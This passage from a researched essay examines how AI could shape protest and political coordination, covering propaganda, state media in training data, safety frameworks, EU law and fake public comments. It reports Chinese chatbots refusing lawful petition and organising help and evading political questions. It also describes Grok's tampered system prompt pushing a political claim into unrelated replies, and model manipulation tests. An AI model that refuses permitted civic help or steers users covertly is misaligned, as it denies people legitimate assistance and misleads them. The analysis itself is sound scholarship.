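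An uncensored chatbot might therefore make little difference to people who never think of asking it about politics. One that regularly brought up foreign news could matter much more, because a few months of encouragement were enough to create a lasting habit. As long as people didn't think to ask about such subjects, a government could prevent that habit from forming by ensuring that the assistants they use every day never raised them, without having the assistants refuse any questions.

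### How television made East Germans more content

Western television was the biggest gap in East German censorship. Most East Germans could watch it at home, and many scholars believed it had turned them against their government by showing them how much better people lived in the West.

Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found the opposite in *Opium for the Masses*. They could compare people who could watch with people who couldn't, because hills and distance kept the signal from most of the Dresden district. They used a secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, that an East German research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn, so they had some reason to answer honestly.

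West German television made viewers more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the government. Kern and Hainmueller think this was because people watched it mainly for entertainment, which made their lives more bearable. The pattern of applications to leave the country also fits their conclusion, although the comparison assumes that people around Dresden had no other reason to be unusually dissatisfied.

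The Monkey Cage (2011) describes a later study in which Kern compared similar counties with and without the Western television signal. He found no support for the common view that Western television helped the 1989 protests spread. Western news may still have hurt the government by exposing its censorship. PoliSciData's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability* summarises a study of weekly approval surveys during the 1989 wave of emigration, which found that East Germans disapproved of censorship on their own television when Western reports allowed them to detect it.

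AI might make people more content in the same way, whether or not a government planned it. If people enjoyed talking to chatbots enough to mind their circumstances less, a government wouldn't need the chatbots to praise its leaders. This would be hard to call manipulation, because nobody would have to deceive the users, and many of them would be glad of the company.

### Propaganda that people don't believe

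Propaganda can also discourage protest without making people like the government. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* reports a survey experiment in which Huang showed people in China crude, heavy-handed messages from a government campaign running at the time. The messages worsened their opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest. Huang argues that people take such messages as a sign of the government's power. Putting the same slogan everywhere requires an organization that could probably also identify people who resist.

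Huang found a similar pattern in an earlier survey of Chinese college students. Those with more exposure to political education weren't more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the state was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. This seems to contradict the textbook study, in which lessons improved opinions of the government. Huang compared students with more and less exposure, who may have differed in other ways, so the textbook study is better evidence of what political lessons can do. The new textbooks may also have been more convincing than slogans.

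Propaganda could also affect what people think others believe. Someone who thinks a slogan is ridiculous may still suspect that their neighbours believe it, and so expect few people to join a protest.

AI might not make propaganda better at showing a government's power. Large parades and identical posters show power partly because they are expensive and everyone can see them, while friendly advice in a private chat is neither expensive nor public. A government that moved its propaganda from public displays to personal AI assistants might persuade more people individually, but give them less reason to fear it or to think that others were loyal.

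### State media in chatbots' training data

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. Private newspapers often charge readers, while state media usually give their articles away, so government text is easy to collect. Censorship increases the influence of that text by removing text that disagrees with it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how state media and censorship could affect a model's answers, even when the government has no authority over the company that built the model.

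They first searched a large public collection of web text used for training for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part, closely matched such articles, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. Removing the government's own websites would therefore leave most of the matching documents in the collection.

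The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional documents to see whether its answers would change. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect, so the change didn't come only from training on more Chinese news. The original model had described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that "China is a democratic country".

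Commercial models showed signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, and raters compared the translated answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time. Several models showed a similar pattern on questions that real users had asked.

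The researchers also examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that the results of each of their studies have other possible explanations. Together, the studies make a good case that state media affects chatbots. But the comparisons show only which of two answers was more favourable, not by how much, so an answer could win 75 per cent of the time because of one kinder adjective.

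Readers might also trust the chatbot more than the state newspaper, because they can't see where its answer came from. Waight and colleagues worry about this, but they didn't measure what readers came to believe. A better opinion of the government also doesn't always mean fewer protests, as VK's apparent effects in Russia suggest.

Developers can partly resist this influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian-language training data to reduce state propaganda. They used a list of sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and also filtered some topics on which Russian law suppresses one side. On gay rights, for instance, the Russian-language web contains far more of the official view than it would if people could disagree safely. Filtering doesn't restore what people would otherwise have written, and developers have to decide which opinions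 count as propaganda. But it may still produce a less slanted model than training on the unfiltered data would.

### When a chatbot refuses to help organise

A government can hinder organisers without changing what they want if the AI they use refuses to help. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots for help with lawful, non-violent political activities, such as organising a petition. They changed only the place names and the word for the government, so the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

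| Where the developers are based | Refused when about China | Refused when about a foreign democracy | Refused when about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (4 models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States (4 models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked for the same advice for Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

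Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organise other people, and whether the aim was to support or oppose the government. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all the places:

| Aim of the request | Express an opinion | Organise others |
|---|---|---|
| Support the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Oppose the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

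The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help criticise it. China's human censors also targeted organising, but they mostly left criticism alone, while the models refused about two-fifths of requests that only opposed the government. When the researchers asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests, three could tell criticism from organising about 95 per cent of the time, so confusing the two probably doesn't explain the refusals. Developers may have made the models overcautious because they have more to lose from a forbidden answer than from an unnecessary refusal. That would hurt the government too, because rulers learn about local problems from people who complain.

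The experiment doesn't show that Chinese law caused the refusals. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, and Chinese companies differ from American ones in their training data and safety methods. When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about a foreign country fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing it, which they did in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English.

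These refusals weaken the case that AI will help people organise, because a warehouse worker in China may not get the help with translation or planning that a worker elsewhere would. The refusals alone don't leave that worker worse off than before chatbots existed, since people can still write their own leaflets. They could if people came to rely on AI for most of their writing and found that it worked for everything except politics. Researchers could count the posts deleted from Chinese social media, but refusals are harder for outsiders to notice because only the user sees them.

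### Writing assistants and companions

A writing assistant might influence people's views through the text it suggests as they write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. The people who had this assistant moved towards its side, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. The experiment didn't measure political action, and people's views of social media may be easier to shift than their views of a ruler.

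An assistant could also affect coordination by changing the messages people send one another. Suppose 200 nurses each draft an angry message to their colleagues about unpaid overtime, and all of them send the calmer version that the same assistant suggests. Each nurse then sees 199 mild messages and may conclude that few others would strike. This would resemble preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, except that none of the nurses chose to hide hers. It could happen even if the company that made the assistant only wanted it to sound polite.

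AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance, could have more influence because people spend longer with them and tell them more. Sahoo worries that AI will replace human company, and companions are the clearest case of this, but Sahoo provides no measurements of how it affects people's values or willingness to act.

The East German study suggests one way it might happen. A lonely worker who goes home to an entertaining companion may feel less need to change a miserable job, even if the companion never mentions politics. The worker may also miss evenings in a bar where colleagues complain about the same manager and discover that they agree. But companions could also give shy people practice at speaking up, and a government that took them away might anger people who had never protested before. Researchers would need to follow users for months, counting the meetings they attend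 as well as asking how satisfied they feel.

### What governments require of chatbots

Liu and colleagues describe Chinese rules from 2023 that require companies offering AI to the public to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. These terms are broad enough that they could cover a peaceful petition, which may help explain why companies would rather refuse too much than too little. Separate rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. They could protect lonely or vulnerable users, but they also give the government more say over services in which people may confide their political views.

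The United States has taken a narrower approach. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't prohibit companies from selling other models to the public, but they might change their public models too, to avoid maintaining separate versions or to please an important customer. Officials would also have to decide what counts as neutral, and they could favour their own side.

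Americans have more freedom than Chinese users to find an AI that answers differently. But either government can affect many answers without banning any opinion, because a company that is unsure what will offend officials has a reason to avoid the subject, especially if avoiding it won't lose it customers.

Sahoo wants stronger public control over AI that affects culture. Citizen assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minorities, would set binding rules. Companies would need approval before releasing new kinds of cultural AI. The assemblies might work in a country where they could defy the government, but a dictatorship could easily use the approval requirement to censor.

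### How much a slow change could matter

Even if AI had only as much influence as China's textbooks, its effect on protest could be anything from negligible to decisive. Suppose that people's thresholds for joining a protest follow a bell curve, with an average of 25 per cent of the population and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. In Granovetter's model, a turnout of r then leads at the next step to a turnout of

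Φ((r − 0.25) / 0.13),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. About 2.7 per cent of people would act first, and turnout would climb until practically everyone had joined.

Now suppose that years of slightly discouraging answers raise everyone's threshold by 2 percentage points. That is about 15 per cent of a standard deviation, in the middle of the range for the textbooks' effect on attitudes. Only about 1.9 per cent of people would start, and turnout would stop growing at 3.6 per cent.

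| Average threshold at first | Turnout at first | Turnout after thresholds rise by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| 25% | Nearly everyone | 3.6% |
| 35% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

I chose these numbers to show how a small change can matter, and most societies are probably less sensitive to small changes. The textbooks changed opinions of the government, but nobody measured whether they changed thresholds. Still, the calculation shows why cultural influence can't be dismissed just because its average effects are small.

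A sceptic could reply that governments have controlled media for decades without getting people to believe in the government. East Germany ran its own schools, newspapers and television for forty years, and its government still fell within weeks in 1989. People who distrust an official chatbot can also try another one, much as East Germans watched West German television.

Those who worry about AI could answer that a newspaper prints the same article for everyone, while an assistant can adapt to each person, day after day, without looking like propaganda. The Beijing experiment also weakens the argument about switching. Most students there had a free way around censorship and didn't use it for news, although many valued that news once they had tried it. People are even less likely to switch if their assistant is good at everything else and they don't notice what it leaves out.

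I think the sceptics are more likely to be right that governments will struggle to make people love them, but governments may not need to be loved to discourage protest. Huang's participants thought worse of the government and were still less willing to protest, and television seems to have made East Germans more content without official slogans. AI could plausibly increase that kind of contentment, and its refusals to help could make organising harder for those who remained discontented.

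Such influence would not necessarily protect a government in a crisis. The young East Germans whom television had made more content answered their questionnaires in the winter of 1988–89, and the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. Months or years of mild contentment may make a first protest less likely but have little effect once people can see a crowd protesting.

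## Who controls persuasive AI, and whether equal access would restore the balance

Equally persuasive chatbots for an employer and a union would cancel each other out only if they reached equally many people and the company that built them didn't favour one side. Sceptics expect a similar effect when they argue that rival messages offset each other.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways that AI that persuades better than experts could make already influential actors more influential. Large companies, political campaigns and states can pay for the best systems and use them most widely, perhaps in place of the professional persuaders they employ. The companies that supply the AI could also gain influence, even if everyone had equal access to it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

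The same researchers think AI could instead help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals, if persuasion became cheap enough. But a tenants' association that already has good writers and lacks an audience would gain very little.

### Equal tools and unequal reach

Suppose a ruling party's campaign reaches 40 per cent of the public and the opposition's reaches 10 per cent. Take the lasting effects from the experiments, about 0.4 points for a human persuader and 2 points for an AI. If the effects of the two campaigns add up, average opinion moves towards the ruling party by

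0.40 × R − 0.10 × P,

where R is the lasting effect on each person the ruling party reaches, and P is the lasting effect on each person the opposition reaches.

| Who uses AI | Ruling party's effect (points) | Opposition's effect (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.04 | Ruling party gains 0.12 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.20 | Ruling party gains 0.60 |
| Only the ruling party | 0.80 | 0.04 | Ruling party gains 0.76 |
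| Only the opposition | 0.16 | 0.20 | Opposition gains 0.04 |

Giving AI to both campaigns makes each five times as effective, so the gap between them also becomes five times as large. The opposition would be better off if neither side had AI, but once the ruling party has it, the opposition falls even further behind without it.

If both sides use AI, the opposition would have to raise its reach from 10 to 34 per cent to keep its disadvantage at the original 0.12 points. AI might make that possible if the opposition had been short of volunteers to answer messages. It would help much less if people were ignoring the messages, as most voters seem to have done when campaigns texted them in 2026.

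Adding up the effects assumes that someone who hears from both campaigns ends up where they began. If each campaign reaches people at random, only 4 per cent of the public hears from both, so the assumption doesn't matter much. Whether everyone responds equally matters more. A campaign that expands from 10 to 40 per cent of the public probably has to reach less interested people. If those extra people moved only half as far, the ruling party's gain would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 points.

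The fivefold difference is also uncertain, because the true lasting effect of human persuaders could be zero. Just before a vote, the immediate effects matter more. These are 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for humans, so the ruling party's extra reach gives it an advantage of 3.9 points if both sides use AI and 2.2 if neither does.

Powerful actors often have more reach because they control the communication channels. An employer can message every worker through the app that shows their shifts, while the union may have phone numbers only for its members. Hackenburg and colleagues expect online services to check identities more strictly as AI improves. Stricter checks would block some unwanted persuaders, but a ministry can pass them much more easily than dissidents who need to hide their names.

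### When the supplier takes sides

Suppose the union and the employer each reach 40 per cent of the workforce using the same model, but the supplier has trained it to argue slightly better for employers. If it moves the people it reaches 2 points when arguing for the employer and 1.5 when arguing for the union, the employer gains a net 0.2 points across the workforce. An outside researcher could find the bias by having the model argue both sides to randomly chosen people. The union probably wouldn't notice, because it would see only its own conversations.

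A model can also favour one side more crudely, by refusing to argue for the other. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested often refused to argue for lawful organising in China, and GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for conspiracy theories. Many people would welcome GPT-5.2's refusals and object to the Chinese models' refusals, but in both cases the model's behaviour, not the user's wishes, determined which side it argued for.

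A supplier's staff can quickly change what a chatbot tells everyone, as happened in May 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In replies on Musk's social network X, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there are victims of a genocide. When one user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to South Africa, according to SpaceDaily. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about a baseball player's salary.

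xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Newsday (2025) reports the company's explanation that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that someone had got round its process for reviewing prompt changes, and promised new checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February too. This time it posted the prompts publicly, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

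Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss the subject. Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, but the company's explanation partly supports this one. Musk himself had accused South African leaders of promoting the genocide of white people. That doesn't show he ordered the change, and xAI said the change violated its policies.

The replies stopped within hours, and there is no evidence from the incident that they persuaded anyone. They were easy to catch because Grok posted them publicly under questions about television and baseball. If a chatbot that people use privately were instructed to be slightly discouraging whenever someone asked about joining a strike, that would be much harder to spot. Publishing system prompts helps outsiders check for such instructions, although they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.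 A company could also train the same bias into the model, and then no prompt would reveal it.

Musk's companies controlled both the chatbot and the network where it replied, so one owner can have the advantages of both supplying AI and having reach.

Suppliers also influence how accurate their models' claims are. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. Since the participants were bad at noticing false claims, the researchers expect accuracy to depend more on the people who build and deploy AI than on its audience. They think persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, as long as it is more accurate than the advocacy it replaces and doesn't give them more claims than they can absorb.

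### What developers have promised

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks differ in how they treat persuasion.

OpenAI initially tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, alongside cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. The revised *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has three tracked categories and leaves persuasion out. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

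The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even among the less urgent risks OpenAI said it would research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe offered Fortune (2025) a milder interpretation, suggesting that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules.

Usage rules make some sense because the danger from a persuasive model depends on how persuasive it is, who uses it and how many people they reach. But a broad limit on campaigning and lobbying could widen the gap between large and small groups, because a ministry with its own engineers can use another model if OpenAI turns it away, while a tenants' association that wants help lobbying the council may have no good alternative.

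Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, does include manipulation. It has a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory and expects it may change a lot. An AI campaign that moved opinion by 0.6 points, or helped to defeat one strike ballot, would probably fall well short of what the company means by severe harm.

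Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that test how well its models manipulate people and how readily they attempt it. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model told to steer them, a model without that explicit instruction, or a comparison without AI. They then measure attitudes again and test whether participants' behaviour changes. Measuring how readily a model attempts manipulation is useful because a model that manipulates people without being asked could affect users even when nobody is running a campaign.

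Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong protection against theft for a model that crosses the manipulation threshold. It designed this level mainly to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It argues that harm from manipulation would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. That argument is weaker if manipulation harms coordination, because people usually need to warn one another and organise to defend themselves.

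The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one automated research. None concerns users persuading people with AI. Anthropic leaves risks it considers less than catastrophic to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company also addresses legal requirements, such as the EU's, in separate documents. The missing threshold therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic never assesses manipulation.

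These policies restrain customers more than the companies themselves. Google DeepMind requires a review of a model's safeguards against manipulation before releasing it to outsiders, but not before employees use it internally. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by insiders. The Grok incident happened at a different company, but it is a reason to doubt that ordinary controls are always enough.

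Anthropic goes further for models that could automate AI research, recommending that the whole industry use controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting round internal usage rules. The recommendation concerns catastrophic harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a chief executive who quietly made a chatbot less helpful to unions. Anthropic also doesn't promise to meet it if its competitors don't.

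Outsiders also have few ways to check what companies do. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes parts of the company's latest update but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### What EU law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

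A system breaks the ban only if it meets every condition, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Another law firm, Wiggin, notes that one condition is that the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the conditions, but they aren't binding.

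Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to make an honest but one-sided case against a strike. The ban would almost certainly not apply, even if the chatbot were more persuasive than any human, because persuasion alone isn't prohibited. If the chatbot posed as a colleague and falsely claimed there was a plan to close the warehouse, that would be deceptive and might well change how people voted, but someone would still have to show that losing the ballot did the workers significant harm. It would be even harder to apply the ban to a slow change in whether people think strikes are respectable, because nobody could easily point to a decision that the AI had distorted.

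It is less clear whether the ban covers a persuasive chatbot that gets many facts wrong although nobody told it to lie. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even where nobody intends to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" might seem to suggest otherwise. It also says that the ban targets influence people don't notice, which might include a chatbot's influence on workers who can't tell which of its claims are false.

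The ban is subject to the AI Act's general exceptions, including one for national security (DLA Piper, 2025). Governments that want to prevent protests often describe them as security threats. The exception doesn't make every use of AI against protests legal, but it could weaken the ban in the cases where citizens most need protection from their own state.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a separate code for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to identify and reduce serious risks. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks they must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Concentration of power isn't one of the four, but it is among the examples they must consider when looking for other risks. The code also notes that a risk can grow with a model's reach, as it does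 in the example of the two campaigns.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) thinks the code's definition of harmful manipulation is too abstract to be useful for elections. It wants the code to name specific threats, starting with personalised advertisements, fake recordings and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. Naming them would direct companies' attention to demobilisation, which researchers have hardly tested. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios at its third meeting, so companies do seem to need more guidance.

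The code's rules on reporting serious incidents suit sudden harms better than political ones. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach and ten for a death. If a model helped to manipulate a vote, the company would probably have to report it only if the manipulation broke EU law protecting fundamental rights or caused another listed harm. It would then have 15 days from when it learned of the model's involvement, so the report could come after the votes had been counted.

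### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. A union that downloads such a model can keep its own copy, so nobody at the developer can rewrite its instructions, as someone did with Grok, or cut off the union's access before a strike. Researchers can also examine the model more closely than one they can reach only through a company's website.

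The union's model would still have any bias it acquired in training, including bias from state media. The union would also need suitable computers and someone who could run them. But it might not need the largest model, since Hackenburg and colleagues found a way to make a small one much more persuasive.

A government or an employer can download the same model, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove a model's safeguards. Company rules against covert campaigns would then do little, because a developer can spot propagandists who use its service but can't monitor a copy running on somebody else's computer. The EU ban would still apply to a company that used the copy to deceive people in Europe, though the authorities would first have to find out who was responsible.

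Open models can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is safe enough, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If an equally manipulative model is already available without safeguards, releasing another may add little danger. That reasoning is sensible for one release, but if every company followed it, the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest. Anthropic makes a similar point about competition when it explains why it won't commit to the strictest measures on its own.

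Restricting open models would stop some people from misusing them, but it might do little to restrain governments and large companies, which can train their own systems or pay for private access. Small groups would have fewer alternatives if a supplier refused to help them. Keeping open models available lets those groups use a system they control to argue their case, but they still need an audience. An opposition that reached 10 per cent of the public would be at a disadvantage against a ruling party that reached 40 per cent with the same model.

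## Which forms of coordination are most exposed

An opposition that can't match a ruling party's reach can still choose to collect signatures, call a strike or try to win over a few army officers. AI threatens each of these differently. For example, AI makes it easy to forge 20,000 letters, but a crowd of that size in a square is close to impossible to fake.

The table compares eight forms of coordination, ordered roughly from most to least exposed. A form is exposed if someone could cheaply use AI to fake or stop it. The last column gives the main way AI could affect each form, which is by changing what people want, changing what they believe about others, or damaging the trust and organisation they need.

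| Form | How many must join | Beliefs about others that matter | Can others check who took part? | What joining costs | Main route for AI influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions and public comments | Enough to impress an official | The official's belief about how many people care | Rarely | A few minutes | Beliefs about others |
| Boycotts | A large share of customers | Whether other customers are staying away | Hardly, since only the company sees its sales | Some inconvenience | Beliefs about others |
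| Street protest | Hundreds to millions | How many will come, and what the police will do | On the day, but not beforehand | Time, and sometimes arrest, injury or death | Trust and organisation |
| Refusal by insiders | One whistleblower, or enough officials or commanders | Who else will refuse, and who will win | Colleagues can, but often too late | A career, freedom or life | Beliefs about others |
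| Voting | Usually the largest group of voters | Whether a candidate has a chance | Officials check the voter but not the choice | An hour or so | What people want |
| Strikes | Enough to stop the work | Whether colleagues will stay out | Usually, at the workplace | Wages, and perhaps the job | Trust and organisation |
| Open letters by employees | Dozens to thousands, with some respected names | Which colleagues will sign | Yes, if organisers check employment | Often little, sometimes a career | Trust and organisation |
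| Agreements between states | As few as two governments | Whether the others will comply | Sometimes, through inspections | Falling behind a rival that cheats | Beliefs about others |

This order is inferred from a few cases, not measured. It mostly follows a pattern in which forms that are anonymous, remote and require little of participants are easy to fake, while groups whose members know one another or visibly risk or give up something to join are harder to interfere with. Voting and military coups do not fit this pattern well.

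### Comments that nobody wrote

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they change a rule. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did so in 2017 when it planned to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites (Arbel, 2021). It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that 18 million of them were fake (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021).

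The FCC received fake comments both for and against repealing net neutrality. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), internet providers paid more than $4 million to firms that produced 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, about 50 cents each. Investigators found no evidence that the providers directly knew of the fraud. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments opposing the repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

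The forgers didn't need a modern chatbot to produce these fake comments, and at 50 cents a comment, cheaper writing would hardly have mattered. AI might help forgers more by making them harder to catch. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that regulators detected bots in 2017 only because hundreds of thousands of comments were so similar. A language model could vary the wording of each one.

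Some people who forge public comments still use templates. In 2026 the Department of Labor received more than 12,000 comments supporting a plan to steer more retirement savings into private equity and cryptocurrency. The comments followed five templates, and some carried the names of dead people, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*, which cites a Bloomberg investigation.

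Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the official comment count for a proposal without writing extra comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that the government's comment website asked how many people a submission represented and added whatever number the user typed. When they tested this, the count for one proposal rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

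However, the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many public comments they receive, and directs them to the arguments instead. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle such comments for the federal government, make this point in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* The FCC's chairman also favoured the repeal, so the fake comments probably helped him justify it more than they changed his mind.

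AI could still disrupt public comment on proposed rules by generating arguments. An agency can answer 10,000 copies of one letter in a paragraph, but it would have to read 10,000 different objections to find the ones that raised a new point. That might be enough for a company that wanted to delay a rule. The agency's emphasis on arguments also helps a tenants' association with no money, because one good comment written with AI could count for more than a million comments that only repeat a slogan.

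### The air-quality vote in Southern California

Board members who have to win elections may care more about the number of comments. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item usually attracts fewer than ten comments. Consultant Matt Klink had organised the emails through CiviClick, which describes itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

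This may not be an AI case. After the newspaper published the story, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told it that AI hadn't written these letters, though he said other campaigns were using the company's AI tool. He wouldn't explain how CiviClick had produced the letters, citing confidentiality agreements.

It is also unclear how many letters were fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments, and only five replied. Two had sent letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Clevinger suggested that people might have forgotten sending letters, but that wouldn't explain an email that thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his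 own agency had written, or several messages sent from the same CiviClick address under different people's names.

Klink claimed that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was advertising his own work. The board had other reasons to vote no. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes that a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, that about 250 people joined the meeting, and that many opponents were worried about the cost of new appliances. Still, two members voting the other way would have reversed the result, so the emails could have mattered even if they had little influence.

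A campaign of fake letters misleads the officials residents are trying to persuade, but it doesn't stop residents from cooperating with one another. Once officials suspect that most letters are fake, 500 real ones lose much of their influence, even if the writers are sincere and well organised.

The case prompted California's legislators to pass a bill in August 2026 that would ban knowingly using AI to falsely claim that a real person contacted a government agency. Agencies also wouldn't have to treat messages from AI as if they came from humans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). The second provision might protect letters from real people, but an agency could also misuse it to ignore residents who had asked a chatbot to improve their English.

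Checking names wouldn't catch every letter that misrepresents its sender's views. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, a film archivist describes a campaign website that offered to help people write to California's attorney general. The archivist typed a message thanking him for trying to block a merger between two film studios, but the website drafted a letter in the archivist's name that invented a memory of looking for work and urged him to drop his opposition. Users could review the draft before sending it, but someone in a hurry might not have read it, and the name and email address would have been genuine.

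Officials can expose some of these letters by answering them. Takemura describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who replied to letters that seemed to come from constituents and learned that those people hadn't written them.

### Nepal's protests and the vote on Discord

A crowd is much harder to fake than a pile of letters, but organisers often use the internet to gather one. In September 2025 Nepal's government banned social media platforms, and young people who were already angry about corruption began to protest. Prime Minister Khadga Prasad Oli resigned on 9 September, the day after a police crackdown, according to OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the final death toll at 74.

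Hami Nepal, a small non-profit, mobilised many of the protesters through Instagram and the chat service Discord (Reuters' *Young activists who toppled Nepal's government now picking new leaders* (2025)). Protesters got round the social media ban with software that hid their location and flyers with QR codes, according to the encyclopaedia article *2025 Nepalese Gen Z protests*.

Nepal's ban on apps may even have made coordination easier, because everyone lost the same apps at once and knew that everyone else had too. When loaves of bread shrank in Egypt, by contrast, people were unsure how many others had noticed. A government that quietly filled the apps with AI-generated distractions would not have given people the shared signal that the ban did.

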